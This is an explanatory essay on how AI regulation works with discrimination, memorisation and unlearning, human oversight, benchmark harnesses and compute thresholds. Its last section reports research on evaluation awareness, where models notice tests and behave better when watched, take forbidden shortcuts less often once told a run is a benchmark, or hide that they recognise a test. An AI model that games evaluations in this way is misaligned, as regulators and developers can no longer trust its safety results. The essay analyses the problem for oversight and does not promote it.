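Deleting the attribute does stop the model from treating two applicants differently when their group is the only difference between them. The remaining gap may be lawful. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way of reaching a legitimate aim. A hospital may have a defence if district 1 simply has more qualified nurses, but probably not if the model learned to prefer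 district 1 from managers who disliked group B.

Ignoring an attribute can make a model unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examines predictions of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Women there reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a tool that ignored sex overestimated the risk that women would reoffend.

An employer that has deleted the attribute also can't check for a gap. In the example above, its records would show the rates of 50% and 10% by district, but not the 42% and 18%. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addressed this by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission was due to apply from August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments,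 in force since July 2026, that moved the permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, only Sweden supported the Commission's version without reservations during the negotiations. The other governments were reluctant to give companies so much discretion over sensitive data.

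Their caution limits testing. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period runs out. But the bias can return when the applicants change or the developer retrains the model, and by then the company may have no earlier data to compare with. Spain raised this problem in its 2021 comments, suggesting that companies might need to keep a baseline for longer. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so regulators have yet to show how they will apply Article 10.

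### What a model keeps of its training data

Some people imagine that a model holds its training data as files, so they may wrongly expect the company to be able to find one and delete it. AI companies tend to say the opposite, that a model learns from the data and stores none of it. People who believe this may not expect a chatbot to recite a song it saw in training, though chatbots can do this.

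Recitation is possible because training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the text. If a passage occurs many times in the data, those probabilities can get close to 1. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, software that samples tokens according to these probabilities will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 practically never. A memorised passage is therefore one where the model gives the correct token a probability close to 1 at every step. Prompting the model with the right opening line will make it produce the passage, even though nobody could find the words by searching the weights.

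*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models reproduced more of their training text when the model was larger, when the text occurred more often in the data, and when the prompt contained more of it. Famous passages and standard legal wording are typical examples of reproduced text. Lin points out that most output recombines patterns from many sources. A model can therefore store the chorus of a hit song almost word for word while retaining nothing recognisable of a song that appeared in its data once.

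Deleting the original text afterwards doesn't change any of this. An average is a much simpler example than a model. If five salaries are €30,000, €35,000, €40,000, €45,000 and €100,000, their average is €50,000. If the highest earner asks the company to delete their salary and a clerk removes it from the spreadsheet, a report already sent out will still give the average as €50,000. The clerk can work out the new average, €37,500, by subtracting €100,000 from the total and dividing by four.

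Each step of training a language model starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. To find out what the model would have been like without one record, the developer would therefore generally have to train it again without that record.

### How regulators and courts have decided

Data protection law applies to a model only if the model contains personal data, so regulators have had to take a position on whether models do. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models don't store personal data. On this view, people can't demand that a company correct or erase anything in the model itself, but they can make such demands about the system's inputs and outputs.

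In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data by asking it questions, is insignificant, given the methods people are reasonably likely to use. This test fits the evidence on memorisation better than Hamburg's general claim, because models differ so much in what they can reproduce. It also takes more work, since a company that wants to treat its model as anonymous has to document attempts to get personal data out of it.

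Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, since storing a recognisable copy of a work can infringe the owner's rights. Two rulings a week apart in November 2025 gave opposite answers. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge as concluding that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs, and the court found that the model had stored them.

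Part of the difference comes from what the claimants argued. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argued that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it doesn't contain an actual copy. The London case therefore didn't depend on whether anyone could extract Getty's photographs from the model, whereas the Munich case began with a chatbot producing lyrics. Getty had also dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

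The London judge's "never" is probably too strong as a general description of Stable Diffusion. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) targeted the 350,000 images that occurred most often in an early version's training data and recovered near-copies of about a hundred. Although that is a tiny share, it shows that the model had memorised some of its training images, but not that it had memorised any of Getty's.

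The Munich court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won most of a case against the song generator Suno. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* (2026), the presiding judge argued that Suno used six songs in training, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and that they were recognisable in the output, so copyright can't have disappeared in between. Suno replied that the ruling misrepresents how its technology works.

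The judge's inference is sound for a long and distinctive passage, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. It would be weaker for a common phrase or a three-note melody. A model's imperfect compression of its data doesn't help Suno much, because an MP3 file also discards a lot of the original recording and people still regard it as a copy. But an MP3 file plays the song every time, while a model may produce it only for certain prompts and doesn't recognisably reproduce most other songs in its data.

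| Authority | Does the model contain the data? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's data protection authority, July 2024 | Personal data: no | Discussion paper |
| European Data Protection Board, December 2024 | Personal data: it depends on the model | Guidance for national regulators |
| High Court, London, November 2025 | Getty's photographs: no | Getty has appealed |
| Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Nine song lyrics: yes | Under appeal in July 2026 |
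| Munich Regional Court, July 2026 | Six songs: yes | Not final when announced |

The judge who gave Getty permission to appeal said that the meaning of "infringing copy" could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case has since gone to the Court of Appeal. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the Suno ruling came out.

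The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In November 2026 its adviser Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion on a Hungarian web publisher's case against Google. He advised the court to reject the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He did think a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it fetches articles from the web to answer a question. Treating training and retrieval separately makes technical sense, because Google can stop fetching an article much more easily than it can remove the article's influence from a trained model.

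### What machine unlearning can deliver

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, which for a large language model can cost many millions of dollars. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper version. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it.

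This saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If ten people ask for deletion and each has a record in a randomly chosen part, the developer must retrain between six and seven of the ten models on average. A public figure may appear in all ten parts, so deleting their data would mean retraining every model. The combined system can also be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

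Other methods train the existing model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted text, but the effect can be easy to undo. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models after unlearning and again after rounding their weights, which companies routinely do to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. This is probably because such methods change each weight only slightly. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, for example, rounding to one decimal place erases the change because both values become 0.5.

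Removing a record perfectly may still disappoint the person who asked for it. If a newspaper article and forty blog posts all repeat the same false accusation, a model retrained without the article will still repeat it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader point that removing information from a model and preventing certain outputs are separate aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

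| What the company does | Removes the record's influence on the weights? | Stops the system from showing the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record from the training data | No | No |
| Adds a filter to the product | No | Often, but only where the filter is running |
| Trains the model further to suppress it | Uncertain, and hard to verify | Often, though the information can return |
| Trains a new model without the record | Yes | Only if no other source supplies it |

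Which of these satisfies the law depends on whether an authority thinks the model stores the data. If Hamburg is right, a reliable filter may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood about them. If the model does contain personal data or a copy of a song, a filter does not remove it, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter.

Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with those pictures, and also had to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. Deleting a model requires no unlearning, but it is a drastic response to a request about one record, and a regulator would probably hesitate to order it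 for a model that millions of people use.

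## Rules that rely on a person to catch the system's errors

Regulators rarely order a company to delete a model. Rules much more often leave the model unchanged and require human oversight, meaning that a person must review the system's recommendations and be able to overrule them. Many of these rules rest on the belief that someone who can overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

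Everyday experience supports the belief that a person will catch a system's errors. A driver will ignore navigation directions to turn into a river because the river is in plain view. A caseworker who sees that a family has a risk score of 7 out of 10 has nothing so obvious to check it against. Public bodies still present human judgment as a safeguard. One public register of algorithms, for example, stresses that caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a tool that supports their decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this reassurance "comforting but shaky", since caseworkers may not understand what influenced a result and may feel they have to accept it.

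### Green's review of 41 policies

The best-known critique of these rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world and sorted them by the kind of oversight they prescribe.

| What the policy calls for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
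| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's GDPR | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive for federal agencies | People often overrule the wrong results |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines it, and the usual suggestions don't reliably help |

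Green's evidence shows that people sometimes follow a system's bad advice and sometimes reject its good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained defendants whom a risk assessment tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong results more.

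Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. A judge who detains someone with a low score may want to take fewer risks than the tool's designers did, which is different from misjudging the risk, though that can't justify the racial gap. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. So people can sometimes catch a system's errors, although Green thinks the great majority of the evidence points the other way.

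Green's other main claim is that these rules legitimise faulty tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew about concerns over the tool's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

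Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people expected to catch the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The chief was blaming the investigators, who could have done better but hadn't chosen the software.

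It is less clear how many of the people behind these policies believed that reviewers would catch errors. Green found that few of the policies cite evidence about how people work with algorithms, and that most of those few warn about over-reliance. Some lawmakers may have wanted a person to decide for the sake of dignity, whether or not the decision was more accurate.

### How review can add errors

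Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers then check every claim. They overrule 30% of the system's errors, which corrects 30 claims, but they also overrule 10% of its correct results, which spoils 90. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 160:

errors after review = (100 − 30) + 90 = 160.

These reviewers have some skill, since they are three times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a right one. But there are nine times as many right results for them to spoil. Whether review helps depends on two rates, the share of errors that reviewers overrule and the share of correct results that they overrule. Review reduces the number of errors only if

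share of errors overruled × number of errors > share of correct results overruled × number of correct results.

Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors in this example therefore add more errors than they remove if they overrule more than about 3% of the correct results. Improving on the system's results gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000, reviewers would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule an error as a correct result. The reviewers in the example would improve the results only if the system was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

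An agency adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is a version of a problem Green takes from older research on automation.

Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system doesn't reveal the problem. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. The reviewers in the example overruled 120 of 1,000 results, and an auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that they were doing their job.

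### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is more careful than simply assuming that a person will notice a system's errors. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

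The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it does not require the bias to be reduced, and warn that developers may think a notice in the instructions is enough. The duty also falls explicitly only on developers, who control the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and time pressure matter too, and these depend mostly on the organisation using the system. A different article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias.

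Enforcing the duty would be difficult, because one bad decision can't show that a reviewer relied too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps. If a bank employee approved forty loan recommendations in two minutes, for instance, it would be hard to argue that the employee had read the files.

A developer worried about automation bias could also overcorrect by designing the system to cast doubt on its own results, and reviewers might then overrule too many correct ones. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although people can also distrust algorithms too much. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on all such biases.

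For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, 100 of them false, and each checker has the same two rates as the benefit reviewers. One checker would accept 70 false matches and reject 90 true ones. Two checkers working independently would accept 49 false matches and reject 171 true ones. The second checker increases the total number of mistakes, but that may be worthwhile if a false match can lead to an innocent person being detained. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

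The legislators knew that review can fail. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament, citing experiments, warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. Yet the Act lets some systems avoid Article 14 because a person is involved. A developer can decide that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". People may still rely too much on such a system.

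In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even though an employee can decide otherwise. This narrows the loophole Green saw in rules about "solely" automated decisions. Article 14 has not yet been tested. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into products.

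### Experiments with officials and professionals

Advice can also mislead reviewers who follow it more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence and distinguish it from automation bias. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

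Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, neither bias appeared. The repeat came shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

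These results are more encouraging than Green's account, but they don't refute it, because comparing people's trust in an algorithm with their trust in an expert can't show whether they trust both too much. The distinction between automation bias and selective use of advice also matters for the law, since a warning about automation bias wouldn't help with a reviewer who accepts only the advice that confirms a prejudice.

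*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports similar behaviour among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could reject some bad advice, but it would be hard for a fair system to correct their own biases.

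The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose, from pairs of these people, whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a person they had chosen performed.

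Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but those participants followed its advice just as much as participants with the fair model followed theirs.

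Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. The generic model still influenced them. Professionals favoured women when deciding alone, showed no preference between men and women with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

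The professionals therefore overruled the models often, but they did not target the discriminatory advice. Frequent overruling doesn't help if it is indiscriminate. If the benefit reviewers overruled 45% of all results, whether right or wrong, errors would rise from 100 to 460.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary published by the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In 2021 the Commission had called oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce AI's risks. The two statements are compatible only if the other measures provide much of the protection.

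Newer systems give reviewers more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With a display that listed the steps, participants missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that judged the new interface by its reviewers' confidence would have overestimated its effect on accuracy.

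*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of this evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks. Caseworkers may do better than participants choosing between strangers if they have known a family for years, or worse if they have sixty files to finish by Friday.

### The case for keeping a person involved

The best argument for human review is that a person may have information the system lacks. Suppose a benefits system stops a payment because the claimant missed an appointment, but the claimant has a letter proving they were in hospital. A caseworker who reads the letter can correct the error without being better than the system at prediction, and has no reason to override the system in the thousands of cases without such a letter. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, likewise concluded from a study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable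 in ambiguous cases.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment couldn't test this argument, because the researchers deliberately limited the models to information the professionals also saw. In interviews, participants said their value lay in assessing a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

Some reasons for human review also don't depend on accuracy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) links oversight to preventing bias, but also to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can listen, reply and answer for the outcome. Green accepts that some decisions need this kind of individual judgement. But a reviewer who can't change the system, or has no time to read the file, can't really answer for the outcome, and the people who chose the system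 may escape responsibility.

Appeals also help by directing reviewers to cases more likely to be wrong. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a correction may come too late. An agency can also select cases for review itself, for example those where the system is least certain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it didn't test how well reviewers performed.

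The choice of which claims to review can matter as much as the reviewers' skill. The table below keeps the two rates from the benefits example, 30% and 10%, and changes only which claims the reviewers see. The numbers are again invented.

| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 160 |
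| The 200 where the system is least certain | 60 | 18 | 14 | 96 |
| 50 appeals | 30 | 9 | 2 | 93 |

The improvement is small because reviewers still miss most errors, and many errors never reach them. An appeal may do better, since the claimant can bring new evidence.

Agencies can also try to improve the rates. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to overrule an algorithm and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Some US agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This could reduce careless overrides but also discourage justified ones. Green lists it among the measures that still need evaluation.

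Green would require an agency, before adopting a system, to show that the system suits the decision and to demonstrate, through tests with the people who will use it, that they can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. For routine decisions that need little discretion, Green thinks a trustworthy system could do most of the work, and that too much human involvement might make the results worse.

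Green bases the approval stage partly on a surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But Seattle's similar ordinance showed that staff may not recognise which of their tools use algorithms. An elected council would also need someone to explain the test results.

An agency could measure the two rates by having experienced staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's advice, then comparing their answers with the decisions of the system and its reviewers. This works best when there is a clear right answer, such as whether a claimant's income was below the limit. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a harder case, in which a hiring system selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the developer's 80% fairness threshold. A reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. Nobody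 can calculate how many errors the reviewers caught until people agree on which selections were errors.

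## Rules that treat a test result as a fixed property of a model

If officials could establish beforehand that a system was safe, catching its errors one by one would matter less. Safety law does roughly this for car parts. A laboratory tests a sample of brake hoses, and because the factory makes the rest to the same specification, the result applies to the hoses in every car that uses them. Someone who thinks of AI models this way will expect a model that has passed a test to be safe wherever companies use it.

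The EU's AI Act borrows much of its structure from product safety law. A company must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and again if it substantially modifies the system. But it must also monitor the system in use. New York City makes employers repeat their bias audits of hiring software every year. The belief that a test result is a fixed property of a model is easier to find in how people read test results than in these laws.

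### One model, two scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one setup and 70.3% with another, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

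The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and controls how much of its earlier work the model can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

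ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Those results also vary with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
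| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An official who asked how well GPT-6 Astra plays these games could get an answer anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. Reasoning effort changes the score a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the other. It is also hard to guess whether more effort will raise the score, since low effort did worse than none.

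OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%, which is a genuine result. ARC Prize reports both kinds of score because scores from the standard harness let readers compare companies' models under the same conditions, while the other kind shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

The score an official needs depends on the decision. The standard score is fairer for choosing between suppliers. But an official who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs the best result anyone can get, because an attacker has no reason to use the worse setup. Perhaps nobody knows whether a better harness would add another thirty points on such a test.

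OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations similarly distinguishes between testing whether a model can do something at all, testing how well its safeguards hold up, and comparing models under equivalent conditions. Lin recommends that descriptions of a model's capabilities include its tools, the software around it and the settings for choosing tokens, which a disclosure rule could require in a sentence.

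### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose a company runs 1,000 safety tests and the model fails none of them. It is tempting to conclude that the model never fails. But if it fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses on average therefore has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. To find out what a clean result rules out, statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

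(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that it is. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a company would need about three million tests to lower it to one in a million.

OpenAI's launch announcement reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Even twenty independent cases would be enough to show a real improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would almost never pass all twenty. But if the 0% came from 100 cases, the true rate could still be about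 3%. A rule that makes companies publish failure rates should also make them publish the number of tests.

The calculation also favors the company because it assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. A thousand tests may consist of fifty scenarios run twenty times each. If the model always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the limit is nearly 6%, the same as for fifty tests.

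The tests must also resemble real use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and suggests using real conversations alongside them. This should give a better estimate of how a model behaves with ordinary users. It helps less with attackers, because they look for the rare input that works and can then reuse it many times.

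### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and some use the term only when the model also changes its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

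The 96% alone doesn't show that the model can distinguish a test from real use, since the same question might appear in its output in most real conversations too. The figure also doesn't show that the question changed how the model behaved.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models behave differently when told they are in a benchmark, using a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but an inspector who announced the test to Fable 5.2 in this way would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as one who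 did not.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. A model might, for instance, treat a test of caution as a test of persistence and push past the warning.

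These results may be more consistent than they first seem. The line that peralice added revealed both that the task was a test and roughly what the test measured.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise describes how evaluation awareness can make a model seem safer or less safe than it is. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every safety score by a fixed amount.

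Searching transcripts for remarks about testing isn't a reliable way to detect whether a model recognizes an evaluation, either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison by AISI of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of being evaluated.

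Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for evaluation awareness. Its reviewers linked signs of awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An official would need to know the size and direction of the change to judge how much to trust the safety results.

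Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

At least some of the people writing rules know that a test result is not a fixed property of a model. According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to use evaluation methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and to leave safety margins for the limitations of their assessments. Rule-writers who thought test results were fixed would see little need for either requirement.

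### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws decide which models need close attention before anyone has tested them. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

"Parameters" here is another word for the weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

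6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would be just below the threshold. If it were trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold, and its developer would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶.

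Legislators had practical reasons to choose training compute as the measure. A company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is a single number, so there is less to argue about than with "dangerous capabilities". It also spares most universities and small firms, which can't afford training on this scale. And with similar methods and data, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

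But methods and data differ between models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models at the time.

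Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, though its training compute was the same throughout. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities for far less compute. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous with training compute far below 10²⁵ operations.

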